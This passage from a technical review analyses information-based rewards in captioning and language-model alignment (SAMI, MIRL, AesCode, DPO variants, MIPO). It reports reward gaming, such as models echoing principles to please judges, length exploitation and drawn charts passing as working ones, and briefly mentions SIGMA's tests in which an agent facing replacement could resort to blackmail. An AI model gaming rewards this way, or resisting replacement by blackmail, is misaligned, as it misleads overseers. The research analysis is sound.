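They also tested the captions on people. Participants saw a caption and chose its image from ten similar ones, all from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with the text that accompanied them online. They chose correctly 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's text, 42.8% with the human text and 47.6% with the retrained captioner's text. CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 87.2 to 55.3 during the retraining. Much of the human text described the picture poorly when separated from its web page. For one image,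 the human text was "digital art selected for the #", while the retrained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". So when human captions are uninformative, a captioner's text can become more useful to readers even as it overlaps much less with those captions.

The gain also carried over to other kinds of pictures. After retraining, the captioner trained on web images scored 53.2 on COCO, up from 37.0, although it had seen no new captions. Its most characteristic adjectives were now mostly colours, while those of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical".

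A caption can identify its image without being accurate. One caption wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the participant to find the picture. Dessì and colleagues suggest switching between several listeners during training to make it harder for the captioner to exploit any one listener's quirks.

### Limiting what information can earn

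More kinds of reward have come into use since. *Re³Cap* (2026) lists CLIP similarity, self-retrieval, regenerating the image from the caption, and answering questions with the caption's help. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) describes the aim as losing as little information as possible between image and text. That aim favours longer captions, because a longer caption can always include more information. *CCCaption* (2026) says that reinforcement learning has made captions too wordy and caused severe hallucinations. *CapRL++* (2026), which rewards captions for the questions they help a model answer, reports that longer captions often contain much redundant information.

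Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, limit both the size of the information reward and its weight. They train a vision-language model to describe a picture, reason about the description and then answer a question. The information score of a description is the average, over its tokens, of

log p(token | image, question, earlier text) − log p(token | question, earlier text).

This is the same contrast as in context-aware decoding, with an image in place of the document. Because the score is an average, a description does not score higher just for being longer. A description that gave an angle of 35 degrees and noted two perpendicular lines scored 0.42, while one that mentioned only "some angles and lines" scored 0.08.

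Scores above 0.5 count as 0.5, and negative scores count as zero. A score of 0.5 means the image makes each token about 1.6 times as probable on average. The capped score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and makes up a tenth of the description's reward. The correctness of the final answer makes up the rest, so a maximally informative description that leads to a wrong answer gets 0.1, and an uninformative one that leads to the right answer gets 0.9. The correctness term is needed because a model that confidently misreads 35 degrees as 53 can still get a high information score.

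The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, grouped by type, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward for the description | Mathematics | Step-by-step reasoning | General vision | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 69.22 | 72.11 | 65.23 | 68.37 |
| Information only | 71.84 | 72.42 | 62.45 | 68.81 |
| Correctness and information | 73.35 | 74.35 | 63.46 | 70.22 |

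The combination did best overall, but the whole gain came from mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. On general vision it scored 1.8 points lower than correctness alone. Zhang and colleagues tried no weight between 0.1 and 1 and report no run without the cap, so it isn't clear that these limits kept training stable. The model being trained also supplies both probabilities, which could let it drift, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a KL penalty limited the drift.

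They also used the score to select descriptions during training. For each question, the model wrote ten descriptions and continued only the six with the highest scores. This gave the 70.22% in the table, compared with 68.74% for six chosen at random and 68.02% for the six with the lowest scores. Ordinary training with 16 full answers per question reached 69.76% and needed more computation.

### Reconstructing a picture the model can see

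A model can copy a picture when its output is code that draws a page. In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write web code for slides, posters and dashboards. A prompt specified the content, and an image generator turned the same prompt into a reference picture to guide the design. They compared their method with training a model to reproduce the reference picture. Under that training, the ideal output would have been an exact visual copy of a picture in the model's input, just as copying the input was ideal for the parroting chatbots.

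The prompts asked for working charts, with the numbers stored in the code, but a static drawing of a chart can look the same. Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 89 test prompts that required chart or table data led to a working chart in at least one of the model's attempts.

| Model | Prompts with a working chart | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 44.7 |
| After supervised training to reproduce pictures | 15 | 60.1 |
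| The same, then rewarded for CLIP similarity | 8 | 65.7 |
| The same, then rewarded by a vision-language model's rating | 26 | 63.4 |
| Full AesCode method | 80 | 75.8 |

The pages looked better, but most of the working charts disappeared, mainly during the supervised stage, before the model received any reward. Rewarding CLIP similarity then removed a few more charts, and the other reward brought some back. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction reward destroys working charts. It is better evidence that such a reward doesn't restore them, because it gives a working chart and a drawing of a chart almost the same score.

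The full method adds programs that read the code and check the text, page boundaries and chart data. In another run, Gao and colleagues kept these checks but used CLIP similarity for the remaining visual judgement. The average score for text, boundaries and charts was 89.1, close to the full method's 90.1. The model trained only to reproduce pictures scored 60.2 with the CLIP reward.

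## Following written principles without preference labels, 2024

A language model can calculate how probable a response would be under any instructions, so it can judge which instructions its own text fits. A captioner usually needs a separate network to judge which picture a caption fits. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) used this ability of language models in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* to train them to follow written principles. Their method, SAMI, needs only some principles and a set of queries, whereas earlier methods mostly relied on human comparisons of responses, worked examples of good behaviour, or a second model that scores responses.

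The objective is the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X) between the response Y and the principles C, given the query X. Repeating the query therefore does not increase this objective, but repeating the principles could.

### One round of training

First, a language model writes some principles and their opposites. One principle was that summaries should be brief and to the point, and its opposite was that they should be lengthy and include unnecessary details. A *constitution* is a short list with either the principle or its opposite for each topic, so two topics give four constitutions.

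The model in training then answers each query once under each of two randomly drawn constitutions, and calculates the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions. Training makes each response more probable under the constitution that produced it than under the other one, and more probable than the other response under that same constitution. The new model then writes fresh responses, and the next round trains the original model again on those. Fränken and colleagues ran three rounds.

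SAMI trains a model to follow whatever principles are in the prompt, so someone still has to choose good ones. Half of the constitutions for dialogue contained instructions to disregard ethics and the law, and SAMI trains the model to follow these as well as the benign ones. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models to follow harmful principles.

### Deriving the loss

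Suppose someone lays out K constitutions drawn at random, picks one of them, cⱼ, and gives it to the model along with the query x. An observer sees all K constitutions and the response y, and has to work out which one the model received. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it was cⱼ is

π(y|x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(y|x, cₖ),

where π is the model's own probability for the response. The pick has an entropy of log K, so the response reveals on average

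log K + E[ log ( π(y|x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(y|x, cₖ) ) ]

about it. This is the listener bound with an exact listener. The pick affects the response only by determining the constitution, so the response can't reveal more about the pick than it does about the constitution. The expression is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between constitution and response for that query. It is a form of InfoNCE, which Poole and colleagues were the first to prove is a lower bound.

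SAMI also makes the comparison the other way round, between K responses under one constitution:

log K + E[ log ( π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(yₖ|x, cⱼ) ) ].

Mutual information is symmetric, so a bound in this direction also exists. The exact version would first divide each probability by p(y|x), the probability of that response averaged over all constitutions. Fränken and colleagues assume that this average is the same for every sampled response, so it cancels. If the assumption is wrong, the expression is still a lower bound, because InfoNCE gives one for any scores, but it may be far below the true mutual information. They average the bounds from the two directions for a more stable estimate, and training minimises the corresponding average of the negative logarithms.

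### Two responses and two constitutions

Suppose one constitution asks for plain English and the other for pirate talk. The table gives invented natural log-probabilities for the two responses.

| Response | Under the plain constitution | Under the pirate constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the plain constitution | −40 | −42 |
| Written for the pirate constitution | −43 | −41 |

In each row, the response is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under its own constitution as under the other. An observer would therefore give the right constitution a probability of 88%, which gives 1 + log₂ 0.88, or 0.82 bits, for each response. Down the columns, the split between the two responses is 95% to 5% in favour of the plain response under the plain constitution, and 73% to 27% in favour of the pirate response under the pirate constitution. These splits give 0.93 and 0.55 bits, or 0.74 on average.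 The average of the row and column results is 0.78 bits.

Now suppose the pirate response is longer, which lowers both of its log-probabilities by 20, to −63 and −61. Each response is still 7.4 times as probable under its own constitution, so the comparison across each row doesn't change. But in the pirate column the comparison is now between −61 and −42, and the second side drops from 0.74 to −12.7 bits. The second side assumes that the two responses have similar average probabilities, which is no longer true. Comparing responses of different lengths therefore requires some correction for length.

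### The ceiling

The fraction inside each logarithm is at most 1, so neither side can exceed log K. SAMI trains with two constitutions per query, so the ceiling is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. In its largest experiment, the training principles could form 420 different constitutions. Identifying one of those would take 8.7 bits, but a response gets full credit for ruling out a single alternative.

A few distinctive words are enough for that. If a response opens with "Ahoy", and this word is 100 times as probable under the pirate constitution as under the plain one, the first side reaches 0.99 bits, even if the rest of the response is equally probable under both. The ceiling, which UpSkill's reward lacked, also weakens the incentive for keyword stuffing, because further pirate talk would add almost nothing.

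Poole and colleagues also describe a version that leaves the true constitution out of the sum. This version has no ceiling, but it is an upper bound on mutual information, so raising it would not guarantee that mutual information increases.

Fränken and colleagues report that, before any training, the bound for their first model was 1.27 on one set of queries and 1.91 on another, but they do not give a unit. Their evaluation used the four constitutions for dialogue, so the bound could not exceed 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. A value of 1.91 nats would need at least seven constitutions, so the figures are probably in bits, although the published training code uses natural logarithms. If so, the second set of queries started within 0.09 bits of the ceiling, and the bound could hardly rise on those queries, even though the trained model later did best on them.

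### Dialogue, summaries and a larger model

The first experiment used Mistral 7B, an open model without instruction training, and queries that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. Claude Opus, a much stronger model, wrote principles about being helpful and harmless, and Fränken and colleagues shortened them by hand. The evaluation used 250 helpfulness queries and 250 harmlessness queries. GPT-4 compared two responses, presented in random order, and chose the one that better followed a constitution with principles for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

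GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, and the model's responses grew longer during SAMI training. Fränken and colleagues therefore split the queries by whether the trained model's response was longer than the original model's, calculated the trained model's win rate against the original in each group, and averaged the two rates. After three rounds, this average was 66% on helpful queries and 77% on harmless ones.

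It also won 54% and 57% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, the developer's instruction-trained version. Fränken and colleagues conclude that SAMI aligns models better than instruction training does. With 250 queries, though, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 54% result could easily come from an even match. The length correction also doesn't account for how much longer a response is.

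The second experiment tested whether a weak model could write the principles for a stronger one. It used summaries of 250 Reddit posts, with principles about being concise and comprehensive. The table gives win rates after three rounds, without a length correction because brevity was one of the principles.

| Model in training | Principles written by | Against the original model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
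|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The choice of principle writer made little difference, which suggests that writing usable principles is not the hard part. Mixtral was already slightly ahead of Mistral 7B Instruct before SAMI, so part of its lead comes from being a stronger model. The smaller model improved but did not catch up with the instruction-trained one.

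In the third experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 15 principles for writing summaries, such as using emojis or talking like a pirate, and their opposites. They tested it on five more principles, which asked for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries. The trained model won 60% of comparisons with the original on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. When the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles, its win rates rose to 68% and 67%. So the model did not just memorise the principles it trained on, although most of the new ones also concerned tone.

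### Obedience or fingerprinting?

Pirate talk is the correct response when a principle asks for it, but it would be stylistic fingerprinting in a robot or an arithmetic solver, where nobody asked for it. GPT-4 also chose winners by how well they followed the principles, so it could reward visible signs of obedience as much as actual obedience. These win rates therefore can't show how much of the improvement is obedience and how much is fingerprinting.

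The printed samples show both changes in substance and mild restating of the constitution. Asked how to pick a lock, the original Mistral 7B gave instructions, while the trained model declined and recommended a locksmith. Other answers repeated the constitution's wording. The dialogue constitution asked for responses that are "detailed and insightful", and the trained model introduced its pumpkin pie recipe as "a detailed and insightful recipe", though it had six steps, like the original model's, and one ingredient fewer. The trained model's answer to a question about pranks included the phrase "As per the constitution".

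The pirate sample is more encouraging. The original Llama talked like a pirate but consoled the post's writer instead of summarising the post. The trained model also talked like a pirate, and it retold most of what had happened.

A better test hides the principles from the judge, as Govande (2024) did in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, using Llama 3.1 8B on tasks ranging from coding to role-play. The base model's responses were too poor to train on, so its instruction-trained version wrote the training responses. Govande first trained the model to imitate good examples, then used either SAMI or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one.

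When GPT-4 saw the principles, SAMI won 58% of comparisons against imitation alone and 57.5% against DPO. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing the principles, every pair of models was about even, with win rates between 49% and 51%. Govande had expected this, because the training strengthens a model's response to principles and doesn't train it to write better without them. SAMI's advantage was therefore specific to the principles, and a judge may need to know which principles to look for to prefer its responses.

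Govande also trained Mistral 7B with principles that asked for step-by-step reasoning and for LaTeX, a typesetting format for mathematics. SAMI raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems by 1.1 percentage points. Training the model to imitate its own step-by-step responses, without checking whether they were correct, raised it by 3.2 points. With ten attempts per problem, the gains were 3.9 and 10.1 points. Govande suggests that SAMI did worse because it treats both principles as equally important, although only step-by-step reasoning is likely to help with arithmetic. The loss rewards responses that identify their constitution, and LaTeX does this as well as careful reasoning does.

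### Gibberish and length

Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long, or without limiting how much the model changes, can make it forget what it knew and write gibberish. The loss permits this because it depends only on differences between log-probabilities. In the two-by-two example, lowering all four by 30 leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in it keeps fluent English probable. The model also acts as its own listener, and both roles are trained together, so it could develop a private code, as some UpSkill models did.

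Fränken and colleagues' main safeguard was to train very little. The three rounds took two, four and six gradient steps, with 128 queries per step. Because each round restarted from the original model, the final version was only six steps from it. They also considered a KL penalty, but it complicated the method and did not help in early tests. In the third experiment, they doubled the number of steps because they expected more varied principles to make overfitting less likely.

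The training responses probably also helped. They were the model's own most likely responses, so the first round contained only text that the original model would have written. By the third round, they came from a model only four steps from the original, so a private code had little chance to appear and be reinforced. DialoGPT's training on a similar score had no such limit. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but the loss would presumably still lead to it if training continued.

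Because SAMI trains on the model's own responses, it can only strengthen a connection that already exists. If the original model tended to write long summaries when asked for short ones, and short summaries when asked for long ones, each response would still show which constitution it was written under, and training would reinforce the mistake. Fränken and colleagues say the method needs at least a weak initial link between the principles and appropriate behaviour.

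They attribute the growing length of the dialogue responses to the way their loss normalises for length, which implicitly rewards longer responses, as DPO does. Small differences in token probability also add up over a longer response. If each token is only 2% more probable under the right constitution than under the wrong one, an observer comparing the two would give the right one a probability of about 73% after 50 tokens and 98% after 200. Responses became shorter when the principles asked for concise summaries.

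### Variants from 2025 and 2026

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation combined a SAMI-style loss with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small Gemma 3 model for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly, and added a smaller reward for responses that identified their principle. The principles came from the broadcaster's editorial policies. They trained on two sets of principles, which differed in their machine-written opposites. The opposites in the first set were simple negations that shared many words with the originals, while those in the second described different ways of working.

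In the table, the bound measures how well a response's principle can be picked out from three candidates, so it cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPQA contains hard science questions.

| Training | Bound (nats) | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Format reward with random noise | 0.01 | 33.9% | 18.3% |
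| Information terms, first set | 0.10 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| Information terms, second set | 0.09 | 50.2% | 20.5% |

The two sets produced almost the same bound but had opposite effects on truthfulness. Seneque and colleagues describe the result of the first set as "style over substance" and conclude that the content of the information matters more than the amount. Both bounds are less than a tenth of the ceiling, so the responses carried little information about either set of principles.

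The benchmark scores need some caution. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Every GPQA score in the table is below that, and the gains may come from answering in the expected format. TruthfulQA counts evasive answers as correct, such as the reply "I have no comment" that the model trained on the second set gave when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds.

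Another variant adds feedback on response quality. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) replaced the constitution with a set of weights, such as how much helpfulness should count relative to harmlessness. Earlier models trained with such weights often wrote similar responses whatever the weights were. Xie and colleagues therefore compared each response's probability under the weights that produced it with its probability under other weights, as in the first side of SAMI's loss. Separate reward models scored the responses on each quality, and a DPO loss made the better ones more probable.

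They also stopped the information term from raising the probability of a response under its own weights, to keep the model from overfitting to what it had just written. The term can only lower that response's probability under the wrong weights, so the reward models determine which responses should become more common. SAMI, by contrast, makes a response more probable under its constitution whether or not the response is good. Nam and colleagues stayed closer to SAMI by training without outside feedback, but contrasted whole prompts instead of principles.

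Models can also be trained on written principles without an information term. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote its own training dilemmas from a document describing how it should behave. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model also wrote a marking guide for each dilemma, then graded its own responses against the guide and the document.

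After training on the best responses, the model misbehaved in 3.8% of tests, down from 79.1%. In these tests, an email agent facing replacement could resort to blackmail, leaking information or murder. On another test, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while its performance on harmless versions of the same tasks did not change. Grading against the document alone raised the harm score to 26.7, so the reduction depended on the specific marking guides.

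Unlike mutual information, a grade can distinguish a response that follows a principle from one that only reveals it. But the grade's accuracy depends on the model's judgement, and Zhang and colleagues started from a far more capable model than Mistral 7B. They compared their method with other ways of training on principles but not with SAMI, so it is unclear how much adding an information term would improve their method.

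## Preference training with responses to the wrong prompt, 2025 to 2026

SAMI introduced its own loss and needed a very short training run to keep the model from writing gibberish. In 2026, Nam and colleagues pursued a similar aim with an existing method, direct preference optimization (DPO), but changed the training data. DPO usually trains a model on human comparisons of responses. In their version, the preferred response answers the right prompt, and the rejected one answers a different prompt or ignores what the user said about themselves.

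### How DPO works

In the usual way of training on human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then raises the predicted reward under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss can replace the last two stages.

Like much earlier work, they assumed that the chance of someone preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends on the difference between their rewards:

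σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relationship for the reward. With p for the reference model and π for the trained one, it becomes

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / p(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

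The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. The remaining loss contains only probabilities from the two models:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / p(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / p(y⁻|x)] ).

If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 8, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.27, because DPO gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

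The loss would also be 0.31 if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 5 and 15, although the preferred response would be about 150 times less likely than before. In practice, both log-probabilities often fall. Two of the 2025 papers that connect DPO with mutual information aim to prevent this.

### One loss, three kinds of information

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, interpret DPO as maximising I(Y;C|X), where X is the prompt, Y a response, and C a label that shows whether people chose or rejected the response. This is the information a response gives about its label, not about the instruction. It cannot exceed 1 bit, and a superficial difference between responses could account for all of it. If people always chose the longer response, for example, length alone would reveal the label.

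DPO doesn't change this information, because the prompts, responses and labels all come from a fixed data set, as the recordings and transcripts did in speech recognition. Training improves only the listener, which here is the ratio π(y|x)/p(y|x), and so tightens an InfoNCE bound. Unusually, this listener contains a language model, which can then write responses. DPO also matches InfoNCE less closely than it appears to, because the bound contrasts true pairs with mismatched ones, but a rejected response with the label "rejected" is a correctly matched pair.

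Xiao and colleagues then replaced InfoNCE with another lower bound, which led them to the loss

−log π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x) / p(y⁻|x).

The first term is ordinary likelihood training on the preferred response. The second pushes down the likelihood of the rejected response, but more weakly as that response becomes less likely. Once the response is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start, the push is a hundredth as strong.

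With Llama 3 8B, InfoPO solved 49.1% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 38.7% for DPO. SLiC, an existing method, reached 48.8% with Llama and did slightly better than InfoPO with Mistral 7B, so other losses can bring much the same gain in arithmetic. InfoPO had a clearer lead with Llama on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, where it won 26.6% of comparisons and the next best method won 20.3%. Xie and colleagues later adopted the same interpretation of DPO in their work on balancing several qualities.

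Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, use mutual information between a different pair of variables. They imagine that one language model wrote the preferred responses and another wrote the rejected ones, and they maximise the mutual information between the model in training and the first of these. They attribute the falling probabilities to the words that preferred and rejected responses share, since lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of the other. In a toy problem with four prompts and ten responses, DPO lowered both probabilities together once the rejected response had become very unlikely, but a loss built on another estimator of mutual information did not. That loss also scored highest on five of eight benchmarks, though sometimes by tiny margins, such as 30.96% to 30.93% on MathQA.

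In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) use mutual information to mean the information between prompt and response, but they subtract it from the reward. Their KL penalty keeps the model close to a distribution ζ(y) that ignores the prompt. With the best choice of ζ, the average penalty equals I(X;Y), so the model should use only as much information about the prompt as the reward justifies. To recover ordinary DPO from their formula, however, they set ζ to the reference model's p(y|x), which depends on the prompt, so the penalty no longer equals the mutual information.

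Whether DPO rewards a response for revealing its instruction depends on the choice of preference pairs, not on any of these three interpretations.

### Pairs that need no ratings

*Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026; later retitled) describes Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), in which the model writes both responses in each pair. For a prompt x, it writes one response to x and another to a randomly drawn prompt. DPO then treats the first as the preferred response to x and the second as the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them.

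The personalisation version keeps the question the same and varies the user context, a description of what the user knows or likes. The preferred response is generated with the right context, and the rejected one with either no context or someone else's. This version rewards conditional mutual information, so repeating the context in the response could still raise the reward.

Using random prompts also removes the need to calculate p(y), because DPO needs only samples from that distribution. The model produces a sample whenever it answers a randomly picked prompt.

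### What the ideal model would do

With unlimited pairs and a perfectly flexible model, the result has an exact form. Suppose the two responses in a pair for prompt x are a and b, in unknown order. The probability that a is the one written for x is

p(a|x) p(b) / [ p(a|x) p(b) + p(b|x) p(a) ],

which equals σ of the difference between the pointwise mutual information of a and that of b. DPO's loss is lowest when its own σ gives the same probability for every pair. So, apart from a constant for each prompt,

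β log [π(y|x) / p(y|x)] = log p(y|x) − log p(y).

Solving for the trained model gives

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1+1/β) / p(y)^(1/β).

Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 + 1/β gives the score log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), with λ = 1/(1 + β), without changing which response ranks first. Li and colleagues used this score in 2015 to choose chatbot replies. It also corresponds to classifier-free guidance on whole responses, with a strength of 1 + 1/β. The table applies the score to the invented example with a generic reply, a specific reply and a copy of the message.

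| β | λ | Guidance strength | Reply ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 | Generic |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | Specific |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 | Specific |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 | Copy |

The specific reply ranks first for any β between about 0.29 and 1.27, but Nam and colleagues used 0.1. At that setting, the ideal model would make the copy about 10²⁸ times as probable as the specific reply. A strength of 11 is also far above the strengths that worked when researchers applied the contrast during generation, where Llama 3 8B was already copying from its document at a strength of 2.

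### Why the model did not simply copy

Nam and colleagues report no collapse into copying. The main reason is probably that DPO trains only on the responses in its data. As with reranking, the original model wrote all of these responses, so a full copy would almost never be among them. The ideal formula ranks the copy first, but no training pair shows that a copy would score well. MIPO collects its pairs once, before training, whereas DialoGPT kept sampling new replies as it changed.

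Training also stops well short of the ideal. In the example, the specific reply has a pointwise mutual information of 20 nats. If the rejected response has none, the ideal difference inside σ is 20, so with β = 0.1 the gap between the two log-probabilities must change by 200. But after a change of 50, the pair's weight is below 1% and the model learns almost nothing more from it. Much of that change can come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response, which answers a different prompt and was already an unlikely reply to this one. Nam and colleagues also used a small learning rate and mostly went through the data only once.

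Neither reason rules out milder restating of the prompt. A response to the right prompt usually shares more words with that prompt than a response to a random one does, so a network can easily learn from these pairs to reuse the prompt's words. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair. That probability then moves to responses outside the data, and the loss doesn't control which ones gain it. Lv and colleagues cite evidence that DPO does make such responses more common.

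One of the printed samples echoes its prompt. The user wanted answers that considered "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters", and asked why someone in a dialogue had decided to come along for a salad. The trained Llama model's reply had the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". Under "Cultural Tastes", it said only that the person might have a cultural preference for salads. It also suggested that the person might want company. This reply was still better than the untrained model's, which misread the question and explained why the coffee shop was the "target".

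In another sample, both models began by restating the user's request to look for deeper meanings, so not all of the echoing comes from MIPO.

### Personalization

Nam and colleagues tested personalization on three data sets. Community Alignment and PRISM contain real people's choices between chatbot responses, from which GPT-4o inferred the users' preferences. Multifaceted Bench pairs instructions with synthetic preferences. The method needs no ratings during training, but a much stronger model wrote many of the contexts.

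A judge model scored how well each response suited the user. A response counted as a win if it scored at least as high as a comparison response, which was the one the user had chosen or, for Multifaceted Bench, one by GPT-4o. The table shows win rates averaged over the three tests. "Prompting" means giving the untrained model the context and telling it to personalise. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

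| Model | Prompting | MIPO | SAMI-style loss | PPO, information reward | PPO, judge's score | PPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.4 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3B | 79.4 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.3 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 62.9 | 71.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

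MIPO did best with all four smaller models. With the largest, it led prompting by 2.4 points in a single run. The scores on Multifaceted Bench are consistent with a test of 84 items, and if the test was that size, the 7B model's gain there amounts to three items. Some results in the PPO and SAMI-style columns for the 3B models are identical to those in other rows, including the spread between runs, so a few may be copying errors.

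The ICML conference summary of Nam and colleagues' paper lists gains of 3% to 16%, and 51% for Qwen 1.5B. These appear to be relative gains. The gains in the table are 2 to 13 percentage points, and 23 for Qwen 1.5B.

MIPO also made responses more varied, as measured by how many word sequences they shared, in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test. Training the models to imitate the same preferred responses made their responses less varied in 11 of the 15. MIPO's result is evidence against a collapse into one stock reply, but not against restating the prompt, since responses that repeat different prompts would also differ.

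### How far to trust the judge

The judges were Llama 3 8B for the Llama models and Qwen2.5 14B for the Qwen models. Nam and colleagues checked the judges' scores against people's actual choices and report agreement of about 92% to 94%, counting ties as agreement. When the judge had to score the chosen response strictly higher, agreement was between 63% and 78%.

Including ties in the agreement rate can make a useless judge look accurate. Qwen 3B, which served as a judge only during PPO training, gave most responses on Community Alignment the top score, so its agreement was 100% with ties included and 6% without them. The win rates also include ties, counting them as wins, so part of an increase may come from responses that only tied with the comparison.

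The judge was also instructed to score only personalization, from 1 for a general response to 5 for one that addressed the user's stated preference. Headings that repeat the preference would probably raise a response's score. On Community Alignment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's response matched or beat the user's chosen response 94% of the time, but the chosen response was seldom written with access to a list of preferences. In all four printed comparisons, the trained model's reply was longer than the untrained model's, and judge models tend to give longer replies higher scores.

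For experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model, Nam and colleagues had a judge pick the better of two responses, which avoids tied scores. They showed the judge each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first or second response. The judge still used a marking guide based on the user's preferences. Having users rate responses to their own questions would be more convincing than a judge's scores or pairwise choices.

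### Which wrong response to use

On average, omitting the context from the rejected response worked better than using another person's context, chosen at random. With Qwen 1.5B, the average win rate was about 71% with no context and 61% with a random one. With Llama 3B, there was almost no difference.

When the context is missing, the rejected response is a generic answer to the same question, so the pair isolates what the context adds. But this comparison also rewards phrases that would fit any user equally well. If a model opens with "Given your preferences" whenever it receives a context, the phrase distinguishes responses with a context from those without one. If the rejected responses were written for other users instead, they would contain the phrase too, and training would not reward it. Some of the advantage of using missing contexts may therefore come from phrases that make responses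 look personalised.

Nam and colleagues also tried using random strings of letters and digits, the same length as the preferred responses, as the rejected responses. The table compares win rates on Multifaceted Bench.

| Model | Prompting | Imitating its own responses | Random strings rejected | Responses to random contexts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 79.8 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 89.7 |
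| Llama 3B | 83.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 34.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 |

With three of the four models, rejecting random strings gave almost the same result as imitation. A model probably learns nothing useful from avoiding gibberish it would never write, so only the training toward the preferred response matters. Any gain beyond imitation depends on rejecting fluent responses that do not fit the particular user.

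Using more rejected responses per prompt sometimes helped. With Qwen 3B, the win rate rose from 70.6% with one rejected response to 81.0% with five, then fell to 78.6% with ten. With Llama 3B, ten did worse than one.

### Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions

Tests with correct answers are better evidence that MIPO does more than encourage a model to repeat the prompt, because restating a question does not answer it. For these tests, the rejected response answered a different problem. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the printed averages do not match them.

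| Model | Untrained | Imitating its own responses | MIPO | PPO, judge with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.7 | 33.3 | 42.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3B | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68.8 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 87.9 |

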